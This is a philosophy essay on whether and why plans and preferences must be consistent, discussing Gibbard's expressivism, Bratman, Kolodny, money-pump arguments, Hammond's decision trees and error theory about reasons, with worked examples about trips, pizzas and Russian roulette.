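Gibbard describes such higher-order plans in his lectures, although his subject there is trust, not consistency. Two canoes have capsized, and a father on the riverbank can save either his own daughter or two children of strangers. Suppose Gibbard finds that, if he were alert, dispassionate and fully informed, he would judge that the father ought to save his daughter. This fact about Gibbard's psychology doesn't entail anything about what the father ought to do. But Gibbard may also call those conditions ideal for judgment, which on his account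 means planning to trust the judgments he would make in them. When he follows through on this plan, he moves from the psychological finding to the normative judgment that the father ought to save his daughter.

He also thinks that everyone needs some plan like this. A person who makes plans over time has to rely on conclusions she reached earlier, without working through them again. If she gave no weight to what had seemed clear to her last week, she would have to start afresh every morning. She can't fully trust what seems clear to her, because these judgments sometimes conflict, and then she has to revise some of them.

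A plan for consistency would work in much the same way. The traveller notices that he intends two trips and believes he can't make both. This is a fact about his psychology. He also plans not to stay in that state, so he cancels one of the trips.

Whether this is circular depends on what it is meant to explain. Suppose an expressivist says that the clash between the two trips is a fault because the traveller also plans to be consistent. If he keeps both trips, he also fails to carry out his plan for consistency. But if failing to carry out the first two plans together was no fault in itself, it is hard to see why failing to carry out the third should be. The expressivist could add a plan to carry out the plan for consistency, but the same question would arise about that plan. So the plan for consistency can't be what makes plans clash, or what first gives planners a tendency to resolve clashes.

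The circle is harmless if the expressivist only wants to say what the traveller's critic is thinking, just as a grammarian can use sentences to explain what a sentence is. The critic is planning, and her planning is presumably consistent enough to count as planning, but she doesn't need a theory of consistency to have the plan.

Someone who plans to be consistent can still judge that a man with no such plan ought to be consistent. Her plan covers the case of being in his position, including his indifference to consistency. If he asks why he should care, she can point out that he will pay for a flight he can't take, and that a friend will wait for him at the wrong airport. If he gives no weight to these things, she has nothing else to point to. A realist would say that he is overlooking a fact about what he ought to do. This might be true, but telling him so is unlikely to help, since he will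 ask why he should care about that fact too.

### Following a norm blindly

The regress of plans resembles one in a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise, that if all three are true then so is the conclusion, and the same thing happens. He can go on adding premises forever, because accepting a principle of inference as another premise doesn't amount to drawing the conclusion.

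The same thing happens with means and ends. Suppose the grocery shopper who doesn't intend to get on her bike adopts a plan always to intend the necessary means to her ends. She believes that the plan applies here, and that following it requires her to intend to get on the bike. But if she needs a plan to go from an end to a means, she will need another plan to go from this one to the intention. At some point she has to form the intention in response to her end and her belief, without consulting a further plan.

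Philip Pettit uses this point in *On Thinking How to Live: A Cognitivist View* (2006), a critical discussion of Gibbard's 2003 book. He argues that a planner can conform to consistency blindly. She can reliably drop one plan when she finds that it conflicts with another, without having any concept of consistency. A child who wants to go swimming and to a birthday party, and learns that they are at the same time, may settle on the party without ever thinking that her plans can't both be carried out. The regress shows that even a sophisticated planner, who can reflect on some of the rules she follows, must conform blindly at some level.

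A planner who reflects must be able to ask, as the child cannot, whether she could carry out all her plans together. Her answer is a belief, which is true if she could and false if she couldn't. As the title of his paper indicates, Pettit draws the cognitivist conclusion that judgments about what to do are beliefs and not plans. Reflective planning may seem to support him. If a planner finds that only one option fits with everything else she has settled on, and she calls that option "the thing to do", she seems to be ascribing a property to it.

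Gibbard can accept that "these plans are jointly realisable" states an ordinary belief, since his account never treated such beliefs as plans. But he should deny that this belief is the same as the judgment that one ought to drop one of the plans. Gibbard relies on an argument from G. E. Moore, who pointed out that two people could agree on every fact of empirical science and still disagree about what is worth wanting. Similarly, the sceptic about consistency and the traveller's critic can agree that the traveller can't carry out both plans, and about what he believes and what he will miss if he keeps both. They still disagree about whether he ought to give one up, so their disagreement must be about something other than these facts.

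"Jointly realisable" is also a poor translation of "the thing to do" because a person can make consistent plans that she thinks she ought to abandon. A madman who intends to press a button and start a nuclear war has jointly realisable plans, but someone who judges that pressing it is not the thing to do isn't mistaken about which plans fit together. Pettit could say that the judgment ascribes a more complicated property, but he would then have to show that two people who agreed about that property could no longer disagree about what to do.

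Blind conformity may help Gibbard answer the complaint that he explains normative judgments by plans but then needs a norm of consistency to explain why plans conflict. If planners can avoid conflict before they have any normative concepts, he can describe this behaviour first, and later explain the judgment that one ought to be consistent as a plan that some of them go on to form. But he can't use the behaviour to show that anyone has a reason to continue it.

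### Do planners benefit from consistency?

Bratman originally defended the norms on practical grounds. People who make consistent plans and mostly stick to them can act sensibly without constantly reconsidering everything. They can also coordinate, since a friend who knows that Timna is studying until four can arrange to meet her afterwards.

But a policy can be good in general and bad on a particular occasion. Millgram compares this to a problem utilitarians face over lying. If a utilitarian favours a rule against lying for its good consequences, but knows that a particular lie would have better ones, it seems he would follow the rule only out of a kind of rule-worship. Bratman saw that his own argument might likewise lead to plan-worship. Suppose the usual benefits of consistency are absent this Saturday. The traveller has free, refundable tickets to both cities, nobody is expecting him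 in either, and he will flip a coin at the airport. The general usefulness of consistent planning seems to give him no reason to drop one of the trips today.

In his later work Bratman therefore adds an argument from self-governance. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, still gives pragmatic reasons for being a planning agent, but says that they don't fully explain the force of the norms in the particular case. Shemmer (2025), in *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

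1. People have a reason to govern themselves.
2. A person governs herself only if the attitudes that guide what she does make up her own standpoint.
3. Attitudes can't make up her standpoint if they don't cohere with her other plans.
4. So she has a reason to keep her plans coherent.

The idea of a standpoint comes partly from Harry Frankfurt. People have many passing impulses that they don't identify with. Other attitudes "speak for" the person, in a phrase of Bratman's quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. If the traveller intends to go to Lisbon on Saturday and also intends to go to Oslo, nothing settles where he stands on what to do that day. This would be true even if he lost no money, so the argument is supposed to cover cases that the pragmatic one misses.

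Critics doubt that Bratman's argument supports all of the norms he defends. In 2019, Sergio Tenenbaum accepted it for consistency at a single time but argued that it fails for consistency over time. Shemmer denies that it gives people a reason on every occasion to be consistent even at a single time. He thinks they have only general reasons to conform. If he is right, Bratman hasn't closed the gap he wanted to close between having a reason to follow a general policy and having a reason to follow it on a particular occasion. Shemmer still thinks general reasons are enough to show how central plans are to deliberation.

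The argument may also prove too much, because it seems to bring back bootstrapping. Suppose the ruler can't give up his end of keeping power or his belief that he can keep it only by intending to kill his rival. Then he can be coherent only by intending the killing. If he has a reason to be coherent, and reasons for an end are also reasons for the necessary means, then he has a reason to intend a murder. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), Bratman claims only that there is *normally* a reason of self-governance to conform. He could reply that a man who can't give up an intention isn't governing himself in that matter, so his case isn't normal.

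Millgram questions whether people care about self-governance as much as Bratman needs them to. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many people long for passion or events to sweep them away. People also have children, or take jobs that put them at an employer's mercy. Millgram also describes a battalion commander acting on orders. If the commander intends to take a bridge but makes no plan to reach it, he goes wrong in just the way a self-governing person would, but his fault can't be that he fails to govern himself. Bratman says at one point that he is discussing people who care about governing themselves, which makes the first step of the argument easier to accept but leaves the commander's incoherence unexplained.

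An expressivist has a different worry about Bratman's argument, which starts from a reason to govern oneself and concludes that there is a reason to be consistent. If reasons are normative facts, someone who wants to avoid such facts can't use this argument. Bratman connects reasons to a person's ends, which may make them seem less mysterious. But a sceptic can accept that consistency helps someone get what she wants and still deny that this counts in favour of consistency.

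An expressivist can adopt Bratman's argument by reinterpreting the word "reason". On a view like Gibbard's, to call self-governance a reason for consistency is to plan to weigh it in favour of consistency. The argument then needs no normative fact, and its conclusion is that people who already give weight to governing themselves are committed to giving some weight to consistent plans. But the expressivist can then say that someone who doesn't care about governing himself is missing something only in the sense that the speaker plans not to be like him.

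Millgram suggests another reading of Bratman, on which coherence isn't a means to anything. Whether it is rational for the traveller to skip Lisbon depends on where he stands, which is settled only if his plans cohere. Coherence would then be a precondition for asking what it is rational for him to do. Bratman resists such arguments because he thinks a creature can be an agent without being a planner. Even for planners, the argument seems to show only that there is no answer about what an incoherent person has decided, not that he ought to have decided something.

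### Is consistency a myth?

In *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008), Niko Kolodny argues that nothing requires people to make their intentions consistent merely for the sake of consistency. He thinks this is why philosophers have looked in vain for a reason to be consistent. He had earlier described concern for coherence in itself as a concern for "psychic tidiness". A person gains nothing worth having from attitudes that are tidy but senseless, and it would be odd to rearrange one's intentions just to form a neat pattern.

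Kolodny thinks the traveller has gone wrong, but he explains the mistake by the traveller's reasons rather than by a requirement of consistency. There is no point in intending to do something one won't do, and the traveller can't make both trips. So at least one of his intentions won't be carried out, and the considerations that seemed to support it don't support having it alongside the other. If he responded correctly to his reasons, he would have at most one of the two intentions, and his plans would be consistent as a by-product. On this view, people mistake consistency for the thing that matters because an observer can often tell that someone has gone wrong before she can tell which attitude is mistaken.

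Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) explains why incoherence feels like a fault to the person who is incoherent. In his example, someone believes she has conclusive reason to do something but doesn't intend to do it. It seems to her that she ought to have the intention, simply because she thinks she has conclusive reason to have it. An adviser who calls her irrational is pointing out what she already thinks, and doesn't need to add that there is a reason to be rational. In that paper Kolodny accepted that there are requirements to match one's attitudes to what one thinks one has reason for, but denied that there is always a reason to satisfy them.

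In *Coherence as competence*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) argues for a related view, that the cases we call blatantly irrational match the standard list of coherence requirements only very imperfectly. She thinks many of the standard examples bother us because the person shows a bad disposition. For instance, someone who ignores an obvious clash between his plans probably ignores other things that matter too. On this explanation, a critic can fault the traveller even if this lapse does no harm.

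Kolodny's view fits the video game case well. The player has good reason to aim at both targets, so he isn't open to criticism, whether or not we call his aims intentions. The view is less convincing about the traveller with refundable tickets. He loses nothing by keeping both plans, but if he insists that he has settled on spending the whole of the same day in each city, he still seems muddled. Kolodny can say that one of the intentions is pointless, and perhaps it is, but the muddle seems to lie in holding both together. Someone could see it without having any opinion about whether pointless intentions are bad.

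On the functional account, the man is muddled because he says he has settled the matter, but two plans that rule each other out don't settle anything. If he is waiting for the coin, he has no plan for either city yet, and nothing is wrong with him. Kolodny can accept this description and still deny that the man breaks any requirement. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call the failure a fault, and an expressivist will see that as a disagreement about whether to plan to avoid it.

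Neither the functional answer nor the expressivist's appeal to a higher-order plan uses a normative fact. The functional answer relies on how plans work and what people tend to do when they notice a clash, while expressivists take the judgment that people ought to be consistent to express a plan. Bratman can describe the benefits of planning without a normative fact, but he needs one to conclude that people have a reason to be consistent, unless an expressivist reinterprets that conclusion as expressing a plan. An error theorist could agree with Kolodny that nothing requires people to be consistent, but would reject the reasons he puts in the requirement's place.

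## Do the axioms of expected utility follow from consistency in plans?

A norm against inconsistent plans would rule out intending to spend the same Saturday in both Lisbon and Oslo, but it might not rule out circular preferences about pizza. Bratman's norms apply to intentions and not to ordinary desires, according to Metapsychology's review of his *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, and preferences seem closer to desires in this respect. To find out whether the axioms of expected utility follow from consistency in plans, we have to turn each preference into a plan about what to choose, and then check whether any hyperplan fits all of these plans.

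### Three pizzas

The diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. So for each pair, he plans to take the one he prefers if the kitchen has only those two. The derivation below shows whether these plans clash. It isn't Gibbard's, but it needs only his definition of a hyperplan.

The three menus are different circumstances, and a hyperplan settles each circumstance separately. It can therefore permit only onion in the first, only pineapple in the second and only mushroom in the third. The diner could also carry out all three plans by eating out on three nights and finding a different pair of pizzas each night.

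A problem can arise only when the kitchen has all three pizzas. For each pair, a hyperplan permits one pizza, the other, or both, and for the full menu there are seven ways to permit at least one. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 hyperplans covering the four menus. The diner's plans for the pairs are consistent because they allow seven of these hyperplans, which differ only in what they permit from the full menu. One permits only onion, for example, and another permits any of the three.

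To produce a clash we need another rule, which we can call the menu rule. If he forbids himself a pizza when choosing from two, he must still forbid it when the kitchen adds a third. With all three on the menu, he must then forbid himself pineapple because he would turn it down for onion, mushroom because he would turn it down for pineapple, and onion because he would turn it down for mushroom. But a hyperplan has to permit something, so none of the 189 hyperplans fits both his plans and the menu rule.

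The menu rule is plausible, but it requires more than avoiding clashing plans, and it has apparent exceptions. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will refuse a medium slice when the only other slice is small, and accept it when there is also a large one. One can reply that the guest's options have changed, because taking the medium slice is greedy in the first case but not in the second. But then the diner can say that eating onion when he could have had mushroom is different from eating onion when he couldn't. To accept the guest's excuse and reject the diner's, we need a view about which differences it makes sense to care about, and the model of hyperplans doesn't supply one.

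Gibbard's account of "okay" gives a partial answer. To believe an option is okay, on this account, is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. The diner prefers some alternative to each of the three pizzas, so if he keeps those preferences when he sees the full menu, he can't believe that any of the pizzas is okay.

There are other ways to get from preferences to permissions, however. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule on which an option is permitted unless some alternative is preferred both to that option and to everything the option is preferred to. The diner prefers mushroom to onion and onion to pineapple, but he doesn't prefer mushroom to pineapple. So the rule permits onion, and by the same reasoning the other two. A diner who follows this rule can keep his circular preferences and still have a consistent plan for the full menu.

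Even the menu rule wouldn't guarantee full transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker is indifferent between cups when she can't taste the difference. Given a choice between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, she permits herself either. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and given that choice she requires herself to take three. Offered all three cups, she permits herself two lumps or three. Her plan is consistent and obeys the menu rule, but it violates transitivity because she likes one lump as much as two, and two as much as three, but likes three more than one.

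One could also try to get transitivity by treating preferences as beliefs about what is better. Broome's (2023) annotated list of his publications summarises an earlier paper in which he found it hard to tell reasoning with preferences from reasoning with such beliefs. If "better than" can't form a cycle, the diner's three beliefs can't all be true. But an expressivist like Gibbard will presumably say that to believe one pizza better than another is to plan to prefer it, so we must still ask whether three such plans conflict.

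### The cottage and the flat

Completeness is harder still to get out of consistency. Suppose a woman can rent a cottage by the sea or a flat in town, and thinks that either would be okay. She would think the same if the owner of the cottage added a new kettle. But between the cottage with the kettle and the same cottage without it, she would insist on the kettle. Her plan, which is again a worked example and not Gibbard's, looks like this:

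| On offer | What she permits herself |
|---|---|
| cottage or flat | either |
| cottage with kettle, or flat | either |
| cottage with kettle, or cottage without | only the cottage with the kettle |
| all three | the cottage with the kettle, or the flat |

This plan is consistent and obeys the menu rule. But if her preferences are transitive, she can't regard the cottage and the flat as exactly equal, because then the kettle would be enough to make her prefer one to the other. The natural description is that she hasn't ranked them, and consistency doesn't require her to.

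Gibbard's definition of "okay" allows someone to rule out preferring the flat to the cottage, and to rule out the reverse preference, without being committed to counting the two as equally good. He usually describes ties as cases in which a person equally prefers several options, but his definition doesn't require equal preference.

Broome has argued that in cases like this it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague which of two colours is redder. He says two of his arguments for this view are inconclusive. If the view is right, the woman's difficulty may come from the vagueness of "better" rather than from any fault of hers. That vagueness still wouldn't oblige her to settle on a ranking.

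### Gibbard's appeal to decision theory

In his Tanner Lectures, Gibbard nevertheless relies on the standard axioms. He appeals to a tradition that began with Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and that L. J. Savage later rediscovered. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the chances in a lottery as given, whereas Ramsey and Savage start only from the agent's choices. If those choices meet certain conditions, she chooses as if she had numerical degrees of confidence, put numerical values on outcomes, and always maximised expected value. Gibbard describes this as work on what it means to be consistent in one's policies for action.

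Much in Gibbard's lectures depends on whether the axioms follow from consistency in plans. He uses a theorem of John Harsanyi's about someone who chooses moral rules as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, she will favour the rules that produce the greatest total utility. In one of Gibbard's examples, the first of two social orders gives Ida 9 units and Jay 1, and the second gives Ida 5 and Jay 3. Someone with an even chance of being either can expect (9 + 1)/2 = 5 from the first and (5 + 3)/2 = 4 from the second, so the axioms require her to choose the first. Someone free to violate them might choose the second because its worse-off person gets 3 units rather than 1.

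Gibbard borrows an example from Richard Zeckhauser to show that the axioms are compelling. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol, but will remove one bullet first if you pay. Most people say that the most they would pay is less if the pistol holds four bullets than if it holds only one.

Gibbard argues that you should pay more, because the four-bullet game offers the same chances as a game in two stages. In the first stage, you play with three bullets and can't pay to remove any. If you survive, you play with two bullets, but you can pay to remove both.

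| Game | Chance of surviving if you don't pay | Chance of surviving if you pay |
|---|---|---|
| Four bullets, with one for sale | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Three bullets, then two, with both of the two for sale | 3/6 × 4/6 = 2/6 | 3/6 × 6/6 = 3/6 |

If you reach the second stage, you are holding a pistol with two bullets, and you would surely pay more to empty it than to empty a pistol with one. So you should also pay more to remove one bullet of four than to remove a pistol's only bullet.

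The argument has to assume that money is no use to you if you die, because you pay in the four-bullet game whether or not you survive, but in the two-stage game only if you survive the first round. Gibbard accepts this assumption. He thinks that little matters here except your chance of surviving and how poor you will be if you do. He also thinks it makes no difference whether you fix your price before or after the first round.

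Suppose a player would pay at most $10,000 to remove a single bullet, $15,000 to remove both of two, and $8,000 to remove one of four. One hyperplan can contain all three prices, because the games are different circumstances. The prices conflict only if she must also treat the four-bullet game like the two-stage game and set the same price before the first round as after it. Gibbard supports these claims by intuition. He points out that any alternative to orthodox decision theory will violate one of the strong intuitions in his argument, and he is convinced that we lose more than we gain by departing from orthodoxy.

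He also says that the constraints that matter most in decision theory all appear in the example. But he doesn't argue there for completeness. Asking for the most you would pay assumes that there is such an amount. A player who can't rank a little more safety against a lot more money, as the woman can't rank the cottage and the flat, may have no exact price.

Gibbard doesn't claim to have shown that violating the axioms is inconsistent. He calls it "a tricky question" whether the constraints are fully matters of consistency, and says he uses the word "coherence" for that reason. In the second lecture, he grants that it is "highly contentious" to count the axioms as requirements of coherence in the ordinary sense, and he explores what follows if we do.

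This admission affects what his theory of plans can explain. If we keep the axioms because giving them up would mean abandoning too many intuitions, we accept them much as we accept other plans about how to live. Someone who tells the roulette player that she ought to pay more then expresses a plan to pay more in her position, and she can reject that plan without making her own plans inconsistent.

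### Hammond's decision trees

Gibbard thinks the clearest case for calling violations of the axioms incoherent comes from the economist Peter Hammond, although he complains of Hammond's "fearsome mathematical apparatus". Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the case in terms of regret.

Hammond has in mind regret over a mistake that the agent could have seen in advance, rather than over bad luck. Savage described a man who is about to buy a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made a mistake. Savage told the story to explain why he gave up his own Allais preferences once he saw that they violated independence.

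Hammond represents decisions as trees, in which some branchings are choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in a consequence. His argument relies on three main assumptions:

- The agent has some way of behaving in every finite tree, however contrived, provided that every chance in it is greater than zero.
- Whenever she reaches a choice, she treats the rest of the tree as a fresh problem that begins there.
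- The consequences she may end up with depend only on which consequences were available, and not on the shape of the tree.

He proves that an agent can meet these conditions if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a similar principle for events whose probabilities she isn't given.

A small case with the diner shows how the proof works. In each of three decision trees, he can take one pizza now or choose between the other two later.

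| Pizza he can have now | Later choice if he waits | What he would take later | Pizza he can't end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| onion | pineapple or mushroom | pineapple | mushroom |
| pineapple | mushroom or onion | mushroom | onion |
| mushroom | onion or pineapple | onion | pineapple |

The same three pizzas are available in every tree. If the shape of the tree makes no difference, a pizza that the diner can't end up with in one tree is one he can't end up with in any. That excludes all three, but he has to end up with something. So Hammond's assumptions give a reason, which the hyperplans lacked, to think that a pizza the diner rejects in a pair must stay rejected when there is a third.

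Independence can be derived similarly. Suppose a woman has a 66 per cent chance of leaving a game at once and a 34 per cent chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 and a gamble that gives her 33 chances in 34 of winning $2,500. If leaving the game pays $2,400, her overall options match those of the first Allais choice. If leaving pays nothing, they match those of the second. But once she reaches the choice, her options are the same in both versions, so if she treats it as a fresh problem, she will choose the same way in both. If the shape of the decision tree doesn't matter either, she must also choose the same way when she faces the two Allais choices directly, which many people don't do.

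Hammond gets completeness much more easily. He defines an agent as indifferent between two consequences whenever neither is regrettable in a choice between them, so she ranks every pair by definition. The woman with the cottage then counts as indifferent between the flat and the cottage, with or without the kettle, and her preferences are intransitive. Hammond's conditions exclude her plan. If she can either take the cottage with the kettle now or choose later between the flat and the cottage without it, she permits herself to wait, since she may take the flat, and then to choose either option. So she may end up with the cottage without the kettle, which she would have forbidden herself if she had chosen from all three at once.

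Continuity doesn't follow from Hammond's assumptions. He gives an example with three consequences, say getting a chocolate bar, getting nothing, and being killed on the way to the shop. Suppose someone always picks the option with the lowest chance of death, and considers her chance of chocolate only to break ties. She violates continuity, because no gamble between chocolate and death is as good to her as getting nothing, but her behaviour satisfies all of Hammond's conditions. Gibbard assumes that an ordinary person would accept some tiny risk of death, perhaps one in a million, to cross the street for the chocolate. Most of us would, but a person who refuses seems excessively cautious rather than inconsistent.

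Hammond contrasts his view with Itzhak Gilboa's, which suggests that behaviour is irrational for a person if she would want to change it after seeing an analysis of her choices. Gilboa expects people to vary in how much they value transitivity or any other axiom. Hammond finds it more compelling to ask whether people avoid regrettable consequences. But the Allais chooser fails this test only if she accepts Hammond's assumptions about decision trees, and she may reject one after studying them.

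### Sticking to a plan

She is most likely to reject the second assumption. In his chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), Edward McClennen argues that Hammond's approach is close to a set of four conditions. Roughly, an agent judges a whole plan by the prospects it offers, chooses in a tree as she would if she had to settle everything at the start, later does what she planned, and at each later point chooses as if the problem began there. McClennen defends resolute choice, an alternative that drops the last condition. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if she would choose differently on arriving at the same options without a plan.

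If the roulette player who would pay at most $8,000 to remove one bullet of four is resolute, she can treat the two-stage game the same way. Before the first round, she decides to pay no more than $8,000 to remove the last two bullets. If she survives and the price is $10,000, she refuses, although she would gladly have paid $15,000 if the game had begun with two bullets. Her choices don't depend on how the game is laid out, and she does what she planned.

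An account built on plans seems to favour resolute choice. A hyperplan covers circumstances, each of which includes the history of the world up to that moment. Playing with two bullets after surviving a first round is therefore a different circumstance from playing with two bullets at the start, and a hyperplan can permit different prices in them. Forbidding this adds a rule about which parts of the past may affect a choice. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, restates a similar earlier argument that rejecting independence doesn't by itself make a person inconsistent.

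Resolute choice also fits the purpose of plans. When Timna has planned to study for two hours, the plan saves her from reconsidering the cinema. Hammond's agent doesn't get this help, because her original plan determines only her first move and she may revise the rest whenever she reaches another choice. Hammond says that planned behaviour is typically inconsistent over time, but that this is irrelevant because only the move she is about to make counts. He has a reason for leaving plans open, since real decisions can take unforeseen turns, but the roulette player knew when she made her plan that she might survive the first round and then face two bullets.

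Still, her refusal to pay $10,000 is hard to admire. The first round is over, she has the money, and she would pay if she could forget how she got there. Bratman (2016) asks why giving plans a special stability isn't "a kind of bad faith", a question about all planning that is especially pressing here. If she sticks to the plan only because it is hers, she seems guilty of the plan-worship that Bratman wanted to avoid. She can reply that the plan gave her the overall prospect she liked best when she chose it, and that she couldn't have had that prospect if she had been going to abandon the plan halfway. That explains why, at the start, she should want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to refuse once she has survived.

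So the planning account blocks the claim that the player's plans are inconsistent, but it doesn't establish that resolute choice is wise. To fault her, a critic has to say that she shouldn't let the first round affect what she pays, and for an expressivist that is another plan, which she may not share.

### What the money pumps assume

Money pumps offer a more direct argument because they involve a loss. Gustafsson requires such an argument to show that someone who violates an axiom but is otherwise rational would, in some possible case, pay for what she could have had for nothing, even though she knew beforehand which choices she would face. This foreknowledge matters because being exploited by someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality.

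The diner might also object that he prefers onion to pineapple but would never pay a cent for the difference. Gustafsson answers by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another would still prefer it if it were slightly worse in some way they care about. If nothing they care about comes in small enough amounts, the exploiter can offer them a small chance of a larger loss.

A diner who makes a plan can still lose money if he doesn't stick to it. Suppose he starts with mushroom and knows that he will be able to swap it for pineapple, then swap that for onion, and then pay a cent to swap onion for mushroom. Of the four possible outcomes, he rules out only mushroom less a cent, since he could keep mushroom without paying. He plans to end up with onion and makes the first two swaps. But once he holds onion, he can no longer get mushroom without paying, and he prefers mushroom less a cent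 to onion, so he pays. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, because the diner picks a plan without considering whether he will later depart from it.

Gustafsson redesigned the pump to catch agents with foresight, and this version is stronger. In it, the diner pays at the start because he correctly predicts what he would do later. The prediction depends on two assumptions, that his preferences stay the same and that at each later stage he will choose as if that stage were the whole problem. McClennen again rejects the second assumption. A resolute diner could decide at the outset to refuse every offer, keep his mushroom pizza for free, and turn down the pineapple at the last stage although he prefers it. Gustafsson argues against this reply. He thinks the problems with avoiding money pumps this way become apparent once the approach is spelled out in detail.

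His arguments also build on one another. The pump for completeness uses none of the other axioms. The pump for transitivity assumes completeness, the pump for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. If a planner may leave some options unranked, completeness is not a requirement, and the other three arguments lose a premise.

The example of the woman with the cottage therefore matters more than it may seem to. A money pump against her might start with her holding a contract for the cottage with the kettle. She is offered the flat in exchange, and she permits herself to accept. She is then offered the cottage without the kettle in exchange for the flat, and she permits herself to accept that too. If she makes both swaps, she loses the kettle and gets nothing in return.

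But she needn't make either swap, since she only permits them. She can also plan not to take the cottage without the kettle once she has passed up the cottage with it. She can be resolute about this plan without ever acting against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the cottage without the kettle to the flat. The roulette player, by contrast, has to refuse a deal she would now like to accept, and the diner has to turn down a pizza he would rather have. So completeness is the axiom that a planner can most easily defend violating.

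### How far "incoherent" can stretch

Gibbard's lectures appeared as *Reconciling Our Aims* (2008), with comments by Bratman, Broome and Frances Kamm. Bratman's comment is titled "Normative Thinking and Planning, Individual and Shared". Broome's discusses a result from the third lecture that Broome named the tangent theorem. In a review of the book, James Lenman describes Broome's evaluation of the theorem's ethical significance as "rather negative".

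Gibbard uses that result to argue that people shouldn't each pursue their own aims, even within moral limits. If they do, then in some possible situations each person will do worse by their own standards than if everyone had pursued one shared set of aims. Gibbard says this "seems an incoherent way to arrange our lives".

Lenman doubts it. He says that conflicting aims can't be enough for incoherence, since one football fan may want Scotland to win the World Cup and another France. He then imagines Troilus and Diomedes, who both love Cressida and compete fairly for her. A demon offers each of them a generous button and a selfish one. If both press the generous button, each has a one-in-three chance of winning her. If only one does, he has no chance and his rival has a one-in-two chance. Each man does better by pressing the selfish button whatever the other does, but both do worse if both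 press it than if both press the generous one. Lenman asks whether the bare possibility of such a demon shows that rivals in love are living incoherently, or whether this is a kind of incoherence we can happily live with.

The same question applies to money pumps. An exploiter who makes the diner just the right offers in just the right order is about as likely as the demon. Gibbard can't dismiss either as far-fetched, because his hyperplans cover wild contingencies as well as ordinary ones. But the diner can also plan to refuse every offer if he ever meets an exploiter, and go on preferring onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion on all other occasions. This plan needs only his own later cooperation, and if he can rely on that, the exploiter gets nothing from him. Troilus can't protect himself in this way, because he has no control over which button Diomedes presses.

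## What is left of the planning account if error theory about reasons is true?

How much an error theory threatens coherence requirements depends on how many judgments it covers.

In *Ethics Without Errors*, Dines (2023) distinguishes error theories about part of morality, about all of it, and about everything normative. For example, a thoroughgoing utilitarian might think that all claims about moral rights are false but still make other moral judgments. One could also hold an error theory only about coherence. Kolodny's view of consistency comes close to this.

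John Mackie and Richard Joyce are known for error theories about the whole of morality. As Dines explains, Joyce first identifies something that a way of talking can't do without, and then shows that nothing in the world fits it. In some Polynesian cultures, for instance, a thing that is *tapu* has a kind of uncleanness that spreads by contact and can be cancelled by ritual. If nothing has those features, nothing is tapu. Joyce thinks moral talk can't do without categorical reasons, which apply to people regardless of what they want, and he denies that there are any.

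Joyce's argument seems to apply to coherence requirements too, even though they aren't moral rules. A man who intends to spend all of Saturday in both Lisbon and Oslo is supposed to be required to be consistent even if he doesn't care about consistency. If that requirement gives him a reason, the reason looks categorical, as moral reasons do. So someone who accepts Joyce's argument must either say that a person can be required to be coherent without having a reason to be, or make the reason depend on what the person wants.

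Jonas Olson takes the second course for reasons in general. He rejects only irreducibly normative reasons and keeps hypothetical reasons, which people have because of their ends. According to Brady's introduction to *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), Olson explains hypothetical reasons as non-normative relations between means and ends. An error theorist can therefore accept that the pizza diner has a reason to refuse the first offer, since on this view the claim means roughly that refusing would help him keep his cent.

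However, this account doesn't capture coherence, because coherence depends on what the agent believes would work, and Olson's hypothetical reasons depend on what would actually work. Take the woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Suppose she believes that she can have her drink only by pouring from that bottle, but she doesn't intend to pour. She is incoherent, yet she has no hypothetical reason to pour, because pouring isn't a means to her end.

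Bart Streumer's error theory covers all normative judgments. Dines summarises his argument, which responds to Frank Jackson's claim that any normative property would necessarily belong to the same things as some descriptive property, and would therefore be identical to it. Streumer agrees that normative properties would have to be descriptive if they existed, but he thinks nobody can explain why a normative word ascribes one descriptive property rather than another. He concludes that there are no normative properties.

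Streumer's argument threatens Gibbard only if normative judgments are beliefs that ascribe properties, and that is what Gibbard denies.

### "Irrational" as a description

If Streumer is right, it is false that the diner ought not to have circular preferences, but his preferences still violate transitivity. Perhaps calling them "irrational" could simply mean that they violate transitivity or another of the axioms.

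Joyce has a test for cases like this, which Dines also describes. People kept the word "motion" after they stopped thinking of motion as absolute, but they didn't go on calling women witches once they no longer believed in magic powers. According to Joyce, this is because the point of talking about motion was to keep track of changes in position, which we can do without absolute motion, while the whole point of talking about witches was to refer to women with supernatural powers.

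"Irrational" seems to have more than one use. If the full error theory is true, a decision theorist can still use the word to sort patterns of preference, as physicists kept "motion", but nobody can use it to show the diner that he has gone wrong, because describing his preferences doesn't show that they are mistaken. Similarly, a poem with six lines isn't a limerick, but it may be no worse for that. Keeping "irrational" only as a label may be hard in practice, since people tend to hear it as a criticism.

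### Why expressivism and error theory conflict

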